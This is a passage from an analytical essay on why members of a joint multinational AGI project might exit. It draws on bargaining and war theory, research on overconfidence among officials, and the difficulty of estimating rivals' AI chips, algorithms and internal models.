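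Fey and Ramsay also dispute that Slantchev and Tarar's model shows mutual optimism at all. Only one side in that model has private information. The other counts as optimistic whenever it is confident enough to make the low offer (when *q* is below *k*), so war follows from optimism by definition. Fey and Ramsay show that optimism and war no longer match up this way if the second side has even a little private information. This dispute over the term matters little for a joint project, because in either model a strong member can leave while its partners merely think it is probably weak.

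### What carries over to exit

The result about one optimistic side applies to a treaty with fixed shares. Under Forethought's plan, a small founder holds just under 2% on average. If leaving would reduce its payoff by 0.1 and it cared only about its share of the prize, it would be optimistic at any solo chance above about 12%. As long as one of the eight small founders might make a discovery that raises its solo chance above that level, the project carries some risk of exit even if every government reasons perfectly, though the theorem does not show how large that risk is.

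The inference from a partner's restraint also partly applies here. If a member with a breakthrough would probably have left, the fact that everyone is still in the project suggests that nobody else has one. This makes leaving more attractive to a member that does have one. The inference is weaker than in the example because a member with a breakthrough might stay another year to learn more from the project.

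The argument that a side's choice matters only if the other side stays peaceful applies less well to a joint project. It holds when one member faces a single bloc and any exit ends the project. With nine founders, Japan still has a choice after South Korea has left, since it can stay with the other seven. Japan therefore cannot assume that all its partners have stayed, and should also consider what it would do if some had left.

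Fey and Ramsay's other example shows how expectations alone can produce a war. Each side has a one-in-three chance of having a hidden weakness. A side without it wins 65% of the time against a side with it, and all other wars are even. The settlement again gives each side 0.5, and war now reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Even a side without the weakness wins only 55% of the time on average, so war is worth 0.45 to it and nobody is optimistic. A peaceful equilibrium exists. But if each side expects the other to fight unless it has the weakness, it will take restraint as proof of weakness. A side without the weakness gets 0.55 from fighting a weak opponent, so it will fight. Eight of the nine pairings then end in war. In a revised version of the work, *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, Fey and Ramsay (2019) conclude that wars can begin when both sides, one side or neither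 side is optimistic. A government's exit would therefore be poor evidence that it had been optimistic about its chances.

Telling only one side the truth can also cause a war. In the earlier example, two sides that have only the defence keep the peace. If one of them learns everything about the other, it still will not start a war, because it knows that its chance of winning is only 0.5. But it would not start one against this opponent whatever its own ability, so the uninformed side can no longer infer anything from its restraint. The uninformed side's estimate of its own chance goes back up to 0.57, and it fights. Fey and Ramsay find that wherever both sides are optimistic, fully informing one of them leads to war if the other remains optimistic.

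### When states start from different beliefs

All of this assumes a common prior. Smith and Stam (2006) defend a model without one, in which two nations begin with different beliefs about which would eventually win a war, and these differences are one of the basic causes of war. Fey and Ramsay called dropping the common prior unnecessary, and Smith and Stam disagreed.

Without a common prior, the dice argument fails. If Alice believes that the dice favour her and knows that Bob believes the opposite, she will conclude from his willingness to play only that he is mistaken. A member and its partners could show each other every file and still disagree about the member's chance of succeeding alone. If the gap between their estimates were larger than their combined losses from a break-up, the project would end even though they had no secrets from each other.

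Explaining war by states' different starting beliefs is weak because the same explanation can account for any war. Without independent evidence of why two states began with different beliefs, it adds little to the observation that they disagreed. For AGI, their beliefs could at least plausibly differ because they have no past races to learn from. One government may believe that the largest stock of chips will decide the race, and another that better algorithms will.

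Different starting beliefs are also hard to tell apart from errors of reasoning. Fey and Ramsay (2007) prove that for any model with rational states and different priors, there is a model with a common prior and imperfect reasoning in which the states face the same choices, and vice versa. An observer who sees only that a government left the project could not tell which model was right. The remedies might still differ, since better analysis could correct an error but might not change a government's basic view of how AI progresses.

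The economist Muhamet Yildiz reached a less gloomy result for bargaining without a common prior. In his 2003 model, each party overestimates how often it will get to make offers, but they still agree immediately if their optimism will last long enough. He later found that delay can occur when each party expects events to change the other's mind, because waiting then seems worthwhile. A member that expects its next training run to impress its partners might delay agreement for the same reason. But the parties in the 2003 model disagree about their power within the talks, and neither can leave to start a race, so the result does not cover a dispute over who would win one.

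Serena (2019), in *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism*, suggests a more specific error called informational naivety. A naive state knows how strong its rivals might be and how often it would win on average, but overlooks that it would win less often against the stronger ones. If Alice played with every 4, 5 or 6, she would be making a similar mistake.

In Serena's example, two states are each equally likely to have resources worth 1 or nothing. The winner of a war takes everything, less the cost of the war, say 0.4, and the loser gets nothing. Equal states each win half the time, and a rich state beats a poor one with a fixed probability, say 80%. A poor state that reasons correctly sees that it will usually lose if the other state has anything to take, so it values war at −0.04 and keeps the peace. A naive poor state multiplies its average chance of winning, 35%, by the average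 prize after the cost of war, 0.1, and values war at 0.035, so it fights even though it has not overrated its strength.

Serena proves that this error, neglecting what others' behaviour reveals, always raises the expected value of war if a stronger rival is both harder to beat and more rewarding to defeat. The second condition fits AGI only partly, because most of the prize would come from the technology itself, which might be worth about the same whoever came second. Serena acknowledges having no direct evidence that national leaders make this error. He relies on experiments and markets in which people do, such as auctions where they bid too much.

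### A test with secret alliances

Beliefs on the eve of a war are hard to measure, so Bas and Schub (2016) studied secret alliances, which should produce false beliefs because they make a state stronger without its opponent's knowledge. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, Bas and Schub found that bargaining fails when a state's secret capabilities exceed what its opponent expects, and concluded that mutual optimism is a plausible trigger for conflict.

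This supports the view that hidden strength is dangerous, but it does not settle the dispute about mutual optimism. A state with a secret ally may judge its own chances correctly while its opponent underestimates them. A strong member of a joint project can refuse a low offer for the same reason, because its partners underestimate its chances. States may also seek secret allies because they already expect a war, in which case the alliance is partly a result of the conflict. The nearest equivalent in a joint AGI project would be a member with a secret agreement to buy chips from a country outside the project. The agreement would raise the member's chance of succeeding alone without changing what its partners offered, and the member might have made it because it was already planning to leave.

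### The objection from commitment

Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that scholars had paid too much attention to private information. Explanations based on it fit some historical cases badly and account poorly for long wars, because both sides should soon learn from fighting who is stronger. He put more weight on large, rapid shifts in power. A state that expects to become weaker may fight now because its rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit its greater strength later.

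The same thing could happen in a joint project whose members agree about the odds. Suppose a member's solo chance is 0.4 today but will fall to 0.1 next year, once most of the project's data centres are running in another country. Each side would lose 0.1 from a break-up at either time, so leaving now is worth 0.3 to the member. Next year, the others would give at most 0.2 to keep it, whatever they promise today. The member therefore leaves, and sharing more information would not change its mind. Its partners could keep it only by giving it something now that they could not take back, such as chips in its own data centres.

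This objection is strong for AGI, because a lead that nobody could close would be about the largest shift in power imaginable.

One reply is that a government acts on the shift it expects, and it can misjudge that shift just as it can misjudge its present chances. Suppose the member's solo chance will really fall only to 0.35, and the two sides will split the gains from staying together evenly. The member can then expect a share of 0.35 next year, which is better than leaving now. If it wrongly believes that its chance will fall to 0.1, it leaves anyway. The commitment problem is real in both cases, but in the second it breaks up the project only because of a false belief. Debs and Monteiro's work on secret arming suggests that hidden investment makes such mistakes more likely. To correct this mistake, the member would need to know how much computing power its partners planned to build and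 who would control it. It could not learn this by testing their current models.

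## Evidence that decision makers overrate their chances

A member that overrates its chance of succeeding alone can break up a project even when its partners estimate that chance correctly. The two estimates then differ only by the member's error, and no deal is possible once that error exceeds the two sides' combined losses from a break-up.

Suppose the member's true solo chance is 0.3 and each side would lose 0.1 from a break-up. The others would give the member as much as 0.4 to keep it in the project. If the member puts its chance at 0.45, it wants at least 0.35, so the others can still keep it by giving it more than it would require if its estimate were accurate. If it puts its chance at 0.55, it wants at least 0.45, which is more than the others would give, so it leaves.

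Errors of 20 points or more are common, even among officials who work on national security. It is much less clear that these errors usually make leaving look more attractive.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that psychologists call overconfidence. Overestimation means rating one's own performance or chance of success too highly. Overplacement means wrongly believing that one is better than others. Overprecision means being too sure that one's beliefs are correct. About 64% of the empirical studies Moore and Healy found concern overestimation, 31% overprecision and only 5% overplacement, though a search for "better-than-average" turned up another 146 articles.

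These errors affect estimates of the solo chance, *p*, differently. A programme director who expects AGI in three years, when six is realistic, overestimates his programme. But if he is equally optimistic about his rivals, his estimate of *p* may still be about right, because *p* depends on who finishes first. Overplacement, which means overrating the programme relative to its rivals, raises the estimate directly.

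Overprecision raises a government's estimate of its chance of finishing first only if it already thinks it is ahead. Suppose a government expects to finish six months before its nearest rival, and errors in such forecasts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 12 months. Its chance of finishing first is then 69%. If it thinks the standard deviation is only four months, it will put its chance at 93%, and that 24-point error is enough to end the project in the example above. A government that expects to finish six months behind will instead put its chance at 7% when it is really 31%. This makes it too willing to stay, perhaps on worse terms than it could have had.

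Moore and Healy measured all three errors in 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes of easy, medium or hard difficulty. The students earned money for ranking highly and for accurately predicting both their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. On the hard quizzes they scored 0.71 on average and thought they had scored 1.50, yet placed themselves 1.36 points too low relative to the other person. On the easy quizzes they scored 8.86 and thought they had scored 8.64, but placed themselves 0.48 points too high.

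Imperfect information can explain this without vanity. People know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they rely on what they expected beforehand, especially when judging others. Before each quiz, the students expected everyone to score about 5.4. When a quiz turned out to be hard, they lowered their estimate of their own score a lot and of the other person's less.

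Under the theory, governments overrate their rank when a task proves easier than they expected and underrate it when the task proves harder, so the difficulty of building AGI does not by itself suggest that they will underrate their rank and stay in the project. Suppose two governments each expected to reach 50 on some scale of progress, and both reach 70 because better algorithms were easier to find than anyone had thought. If each credits half of the surprise to the field and half to its own talent, it will estimate that the other reached 60 and believe that it is ahead. If both reach only 30, each will estimate that the other reached 40 and believe that it is behind. Unexpectedly good results across the field could therefore tempt several members to leave at once, while unexpectedly bad results could keep them in. Neither government has reasoned badly, and each would correct its estimate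 if it saw the other's results.

Overprecision did not depend on difficulty. The students' intervals should have contained the actual score about 90% of the time, but they did so only 73% of the time, and 55% of the time when the students made their predictions before a quiz. A government that has never built AGI is most like the students at that early stage.

### Entering a contest

Camerer and Lovallo (1999) studied a decision that resembles leaving a joint project. Participants chose whether to enter a market with room for only a few profitable firms. Entrants' earnings depended on their rank, which was random in some rounds and based on a test of skill in others. More people entered when skill decided the ranks, so average earnings fell. The effect was larger among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. They seem to have overlooked that the others had volunteered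 for the same reason.

Governments that leave a joint project to race would also be a select group. A government might correctly rank itself third in AI research among the nine founders but forget that the two founders ranked above it are the most likely to race it.

Real entrepreneurs also appear to rate their own chances above those of similar businesses. When Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 entrepreneurs in 1988, 81% gave their own business at least a 70% chance of success, and a third were certain it would succeed. Only 39% gave a business like theirs at least a 70% chance.

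However, the chapter *Overconfidence*, from a text on behavioural economics, reports that too few experimental participants entered when an industry looked difficult, because they underrated their rank. Grieco and Hogarth argue that excess entry occurs because people like uncertain bets in areas where they feel competent, rather than because they are overconfident, and they found support for this explanation. A government with this preference might know that its solo chance was 0.3 and still choose to bet on its own scientists, so an accurate estimate would not bring it back to the joint project.

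### How sure national security officials are

The best evidence on the kind of people who advise cabinets comes from *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025). Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, each attending an advanced course at one of four military education institutions. They made 63,130 judgements of how likely statements were to be true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

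Statements that the officials rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and statements that they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They could tell likelier statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence roughly cancelled out the benefit, and 68% of them would have scored better by answering 50% to everything. They also did worse than the volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, where events that the volunteers rated 95% likely happened about 85% of the time.

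If officials judged solo chances this badly, a member that put its chance at 90% would actually have a 57% chance. That error of 0.33 is well above the combined losses of 0.2 in the earlier example. A member that put its chance at 10% would actually have a 32% chance, so it would be too willing to stay. These figures can't be applied directly to decisions about leaving, because most of the statements the officials judged concerned facts about the world rather than their own country's prospects. The officials were even more overconfident in their forecasts, though this may be because the forecasting questions were harder.

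Friedman also found that officials tended to overestimate the chance that a statement was true. In part of the survey, he asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The average answers to each pair should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions, they added up to 110%.

This matters for a joint project because each side will naturally ask whether it would win. A tendency of the same size would make the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to 1.10. The excess of 0.10 is half the disagreement that combined losses of 0.2 allow. Officials could not make this mistake if they had to divide 100% among all the possible winners.

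Studies of intelligence work give mixed results. Mandel and Barnes found that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian analysts of the Middle East were underconfident. Miller examined 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates and found that they were overconfident at first but improved over time. Stastny and Lehner found that 99 forecasts by American analysts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. These analysts made their forecasts as part of their jobs, while the officials in Friedman's survey gave quick answers, which he presents as a measure of intuition. Careful procedures may remove much of the error, but only if a government uses them and its leaders listen to the results.

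A short warning also helped a little. Some officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and would have done better with less certainty. They were more cautious, and their average Brier score (a measure of squared error, where lower is better) was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who had not read the warning. Both groups would have done better by answering 50% every time, which would have scored 0.250.

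### Two sides read the same file

Unlike officials in a survey, a government assessing its own AI programme has a stake in the answer. Experiments with mock lawsuits show that such a stake can change what people conclude from identical evidence.

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 MBA students 27 pages of material about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. In each pair of students, one sued the other for $100,000. Before bargaining, each student predicted how much a judge had awarded after reading the same pages, and earned a reward for a close guess. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without an agreement. If they failed to settle, the defendant owed the judge's award of $30,560.

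In the 26 pairs that received no further instructions, plaintiffs on average predicted an award $21,783 higher than defendants did, and 35% of these pairs failed to settle. Across the whole experiment, the gap between the two predictions averaged $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in the ten that did not.

Even a gap of $41,800 left room for a deal at first, because failing to settle could cost a pair up to $60,000 in fees. But as the minutes passed, the fees a pair could still save eventually fell below the gap. A joint project could run into the same problem. A member that has already built its own data centres has paid for much of the duplication, so it saves less by staying, and a smaller error is enough to make it leave.

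Stubborn people might both predict extreme awards and refuse reasonable offers, so the link between predictions and failed negotiations does not prove that biased predictions caused the failures. To test for causation, Babcock, Loewenstein and their co-authors ran an experiment, published in 1995, in which some participants read the case before learning which side they would take. These participants made more similar predictions and settled more often. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude that the bias does cause negotiations to fail, and that it arises because people evaluate information selectively. Unlike the participants who read the case before learning their side, a minister reading about a national AI programme already knows which country it belongs to.

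Telling participants about this bias did not help. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Friedman's warning may have worked better because his officials had no side to defend. In the lawsuit experiment, asking each participant to list the weaknesses of their own case did help. The average gap fell to $4,676, and only 4% of pairs failed to settle. A cabinet could ask its staff for a similar list before deciding whether to leave, though staff who favoured leaving might not try very hard.

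Professional experience does not seem to prevent the bias. Stark and Milyavsky note that earlier studies found it in both lawyers and law students when they represented one side. Babcock and colleagues cite a field study that linked it to failed negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards. They argue that people could learn of their bias only by going to court repeatedly and losing more than they expected, and that even then they would probably blame the judges. A government that leaves an AGI project probably gets only one attempt, so it could not learn from repeated losses.

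### Confidence and the decision to attack

The experiments so far measure beliefs and bargaining, but not whether confident people choose conflict. *Dead Certain* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2012) describes a 2006 wargame in which participants played political leaders in a dispute. Players who went to war had expected on average to finish 60th out of 200, while those who avoided war had expected to finish 75th. Unbiased players would have expected to finish around 100th on average, so even the peaceful group overrated itself. Only the men were overconfident. Players with the highest expectations tended to do worst.

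This is the most direct experimental evidence that overconfidence is associated with attacking. It does not establish which came first, because players who already planned to attack might have expected to rank high as a result. Johnson and colleagues also suspected that players in a competitive game might simply have been trying to win.

In their later experiment, 130 men at a Californian university decided how a US president should respond to a hijacking, a resurgence of the Taliban and a possible coup in Latin America. In each case they could make concessions, negotiate or use force, and they rated from 0 to 10 how likely their choice was to succeed. The more confident men chose more aggressive options. But because the crises were invented, there is no way to know whether the men were overconfident.

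Both experiments concern the use of force, but a state can leave a joint project without it. Leaving is more like deciding to enter a market, except that the state's former partners may become its most capable rivals.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game, held between 2020 and 2024. Players represented the United States, China and large technology companies competing to build radically transformative AI. Several teams often reached it at the same time, and a side that fell behind often used military action to stop the other from deploying its system. Players often deceived each other even after agreeing to slow down.

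If several teams often finish the game together, a team that was sure of finishing first was often wrong. But the game's designers chose the rules that determine how fast each team advances, so a tie in the game is weak evidence about a real race. The findings also come from the reflections of three facilitators. Players' own estimates of who was ahead, written down before each move, would be better evidence.

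### From participants to cabinets

A cabinet would have more time and expert advice than the people in these experiments. It would also decide as a group, and Friedman finds the evidence on groups mixed. People with different views can correct one another, but a group that already agrees may become more extreme. Ministers considering exit would probably meet in secret, without the project's other members, and rely on the director of the national programme for most of their facts. Under those conditions, discussion could easily make overconfidence worse.

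Advisers reduce overconfidence only if their job is to be accurate. In final-offer arbitration, where a third party must choose one side's offer, expert agents may at first have moderated the parties' biased expectations. Over time, almost all parties came to use agents, mainly to influence the arbitrator's decision. An AI laboratory that would receive the funding for a national programme has a similar reason to argue for leaving the joint project rather than estimate *p* carefully.

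Leaders may also be more confident than most people. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) used a computer simulation to study how overconfidence could help in war despite its drawbacks, perhaps by making leaders more ambitious and persistent or by helping them bluff opponents. If similar advantages help politicians and programme directors reach their positions, studies of students may understate how overconfident leaders are. But an overconfident government may gain by winning concessions without leaving the project, and its partners may never discover that it was wrong.

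Public statements are poor evidence of how decision makers rate their chances, because a government can gain by sounding sure even when its private estimate is modest. In 2006, President George W. Bush said of his belief in success, "You can't fake it. You have to believe it." A leader who was faking confidence would also have had good reason to say this. Estimates that officials wrote down privately before a decision would be better evidence, particularly if they had to give a probability for every possible winner.

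Laboratory results are therefore a better guide to the direction of some errors than to their size. Lawyers and negotiators read evidence generously when they have a side to defend, so a minister who wants a national programme to succeed is likely to read its files the same way. No experiment has measured how much of this bias remains after months of review, or how much a cabinet would think it stood to lose from a break-up. A bias of 10 points is harmless if the two sides stand to lose a combined 0.2, but if a government dismisses the dangers of a race and the combined loss falls to 0.05, the same bias is enough to make it leave.

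## What states can and cannot learn about a rival's AI

Even a government that judges its evidence fairly may have too little of it to estimate its chance of succeeding alone. That chance depends on how much compute the government and its rivals have, how well their algorithms use that compute, and how good their best models already are. Outsiders can see only part of each, so careful analysts can still disagree by many months about how far a rival has progressed.

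Nearly all the published estimates compare the United States with China, but neither Forethought's plan nor the Oxford memo makes both countries founding members of one project. The estimates still matter to a member, because a state that leaves has to beat outside rivals as well as its former partners. They also show how large the errors can be even when many analysts study the same rival, whereas hardly anyone outside Japan or Germany would be watching for a secret programme there.

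### Compute

Chips are the easiest input to count, because few companies make them and they need large buildings and a lot of power. Chip companies report their sales, customs agencies record imports, and analysts estimate a data centre's power from satellite photographs of its cooling equipment. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a 100-megawatt site can run about 70,000 chips. But the photographs do not show whether the building is full, which chips are in it, or whether they are training a secret model or answering customers' questions.

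Estimates of Chinese chip production differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, 50% more than Kessler's maximum for all Huawei AI chips. Bloomberg also reported a plan for up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend range. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a 910C contains two, so an analyst who mistakes dies for chips would count each 910C twice.

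China's supply also includes chips made elsewhere. Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, reported that Huawei had used shell companies to obtain more than two million dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Oxford memo estimated that China had 231,000 top-end chips in total in October 2025. The two estimates may not count the same chips, but the uncertainty about one year of smuggling is about as large as the memo's entire estimate.

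Washington announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne. Such limits reduce China's supply, but they also shift it from legal sales, which appear in company accounts, to smuggling and domestic production, which are harder to count. A government that tightens export controls may therefore become less sure how much compute its rival has.

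### Algorithms

Even an exact count of a rival's chips would leave its progress uncertain, because some developers get much more out of each chip than others. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) gives an extreme example. The AI company announced in September that it had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a Chinese model, with about one-fiftieth of the computation, for roughly $0.5 million. It then spent about $4 million on a training run ten times as large, and the resulting model predicted text better than any openly available model of its kind.

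A company without 100,000 chips has good reason to advertise such a result, and a method that beats open models at predicting text may not match the best closed ones. But by the Oxford memo's estimate, the United States has only five times as much compute as China. If a new method saves even a tenth as much compute as Magic reports, it can make up for that whole difference, and satellites would not detect it.

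States can learn some of a rival's AI methods from published papers. If a model is open-weight, meaning its developer has released its weights, anyone can also download it and inspect its architecture, but not its training data or the experiments that failed. Because the best Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, American analysts can learn more about Chinese methods than Chinese analysts can about American ones.

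In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist gave outsiders an unusually direct look at the American company's progress by publishing its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki acknowledged that the record would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but he published it because he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

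The record of pretraining loss covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026), who work with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, fitted two trend lines to this record. On those lines, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Their calculation leaves out an unreleased internal model. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss although almost three years separated them. GPT-6.2 had a far lower loss, and the internal model's was lower still.

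Outsiders therefore saw this acceleration in OpenAI's own measurements about nine months after it began, though they might have guessed at it earlier. A comment in gw (2026), *gw's Shortform*, attributes most of the jump to events that were already public. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described a model finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. This explanation is plausible, although it is easier to match events to a curve after seeing the curve. OpenAI's progress may soon slow down if it was catching up on delayed work, but the faster rate may last if it has found a better way to do research. A rival government needs to know which is true to estimate its own chances, and the published record is consistent with both.

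The record has technical weaknesses too. The sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into units for the model, and such a change can alter the loss.

Anthropic answered with its own loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers rarely share such data. Outsiders can now compare how fast the two companies are improving, but they cannot easily tell which is ahead, because differences in training data and tokenizers also affect the loss.

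The pretraining loss also does not reflect anything that happens after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a developer rewards a model for solving problems correctly. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability index, finds that the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If Lorica's scores are on the same scale, a rival that had seen only the pretraining loss would have missed a 22-point difference, equal to about 19 months of progress at that rate.

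### Models that nobody outside can test

A foreign government can buy access to a released model and test it, but it cannot test a model that a developer uses only internally, so it has to guess how far ahead that model is. Even in released models, skills relevant to AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure, according to tests reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

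METR also used private information from Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove details that could help other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people with access to it remained unsure.

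One detail that got out shows how much a true public statement can conceal. In August, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

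A rival that read only the public statement could not have told a research speedup of 1.97 times from one of, say, 1.2 times. If progress sped up by the same factor as research, a year at 1.2 would produce about 14 months of progress at the old pace, and a year at 1.97 would produce almost 24. This nine-month difference is larger than most recent estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models.

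There is a little evidence on how far internal models differ from public ones. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) compares two internal Anthropic models on METR's chart with public models that have the same dates. The internal and public scores differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the chart's trend. The post assumes that each pair are versions of the same pretrained model. If so, the comparison doesn't show how long a developer uses a wholly new model before releasing anything like it, which is what matters most to a rival. OpenAI's loss record includes one such model, which was better than GPT-6.2, but an outsider cannot calculate from the loss alone how much more it can do.

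*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows in a model of two competing firms that mutual restraint is harder to sustain the longer internal capabilities stay hidden.

A developer may also keep a capability out of the models it releases. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to cryptographic weaknesses their models had found and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Foreign governments now know that such weaknesses exist, but they cannot learn from the statement how to find or exploit them. If they test the released models, the safeguards may make those models look less capable than the ones the companies use themselves. The companies have told the American government about the weaknesses, so in a joint project the United States might know of a capability that Japan and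 the Netherlands could neither test nor use.

### How far behind China is

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It combined the results of many benchmarks into one score and compared how the best public American and Chinese models had improved over time. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the model was about eight months behind the frontier. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

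In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) reports Moonshot's claim that the model was comparable to the best American ones. Two tests published that month gave very different impressions of the model.

CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The model scored 32.2% overall, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In one test, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a model receives a known software vulnerability and has to develop a complete attack that exploits it.

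By contrast, Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American model on office work. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports results from a private set of tasks such as making spreadsheets and presentations from thousands of files. Kimi K3 scored 1543, behind Claude Fable 5 at 1574 but ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 1501. These are Elo ratings, as used in chess, and on the usual scale a 31-point lead means the higher-rated side wins about 54% of the time.

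An analyst who had seen the results of only one of these tests would have badly misjudged the gap on the other. Neither test directly measures the ability to do AI research, which probably matters most in a race to AGI. Countries whose models score equally may also still have unequal prospects. On the office test, Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task on average and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8, which scored much lower. A country with few chips could not run many copies of a model like Kimi K3.

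Some estimates give the gap in percentages or points, which are hard to convert into months. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models performed 6% worse than American ones in June. The gap was 9% in May and averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year. A 6% gap may be no smaller than CAISI's eight months. On an index like Epoch AI's, where the best score is around 150 and rises by 14 points a year, a 6% shortfall would be nine points, or almost eight months.

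Estimates also go out of date within weeks. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 24 October, scored 65.7 on a hard coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. Artificial Analysis expected the model to cut the gap between the best open and closed models on its main index from 12 points to 3 (佘, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 2026). By 4 December, it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). New American releases probably explain most of this change, although a revision of the index could have the same effect. On a different index, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed American model within 93 days, which suggests a lag of only three months.

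Some of the variation is measurement error. Epoch AI scores o3 at 147, with a 90% confidence interval from about 145 to 149. At 14 points a year, the width of that interval equals almost three months of progress, even though o3 has been public since April 2025 and many people have tested it.

### Progress borrowed from a rival's models

Analysts who agree on the size of the gap may disagree about why it is not larger. One possible explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. In a November investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate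 them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve a model made by Alibaba.

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations described it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of the three is neutral, because American officials want to justify restrictions and Chinese developers want credit for their own work. The documents show that distillation is common, but not how much worse Chinese models would be without it.

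佘 offers Kimi K3.1 Pro as a counterexample, because Moonshot improved its model after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. Moonshot also attributes Kimi K3's jump in performance to its own changes in architecture. This is some evidence that Chinese progress does not depend entirely on distillation, but Moonshot could have found ways around the defences, or gathered useful answers before they improved. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a Chinese team can obtain the answer to a difficult question once and keep reusing it.

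Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have also borrowed from Chinese ones by building products on their open models. But building a product on a rival's model does not show that a country needs that model to stay at the frontier.

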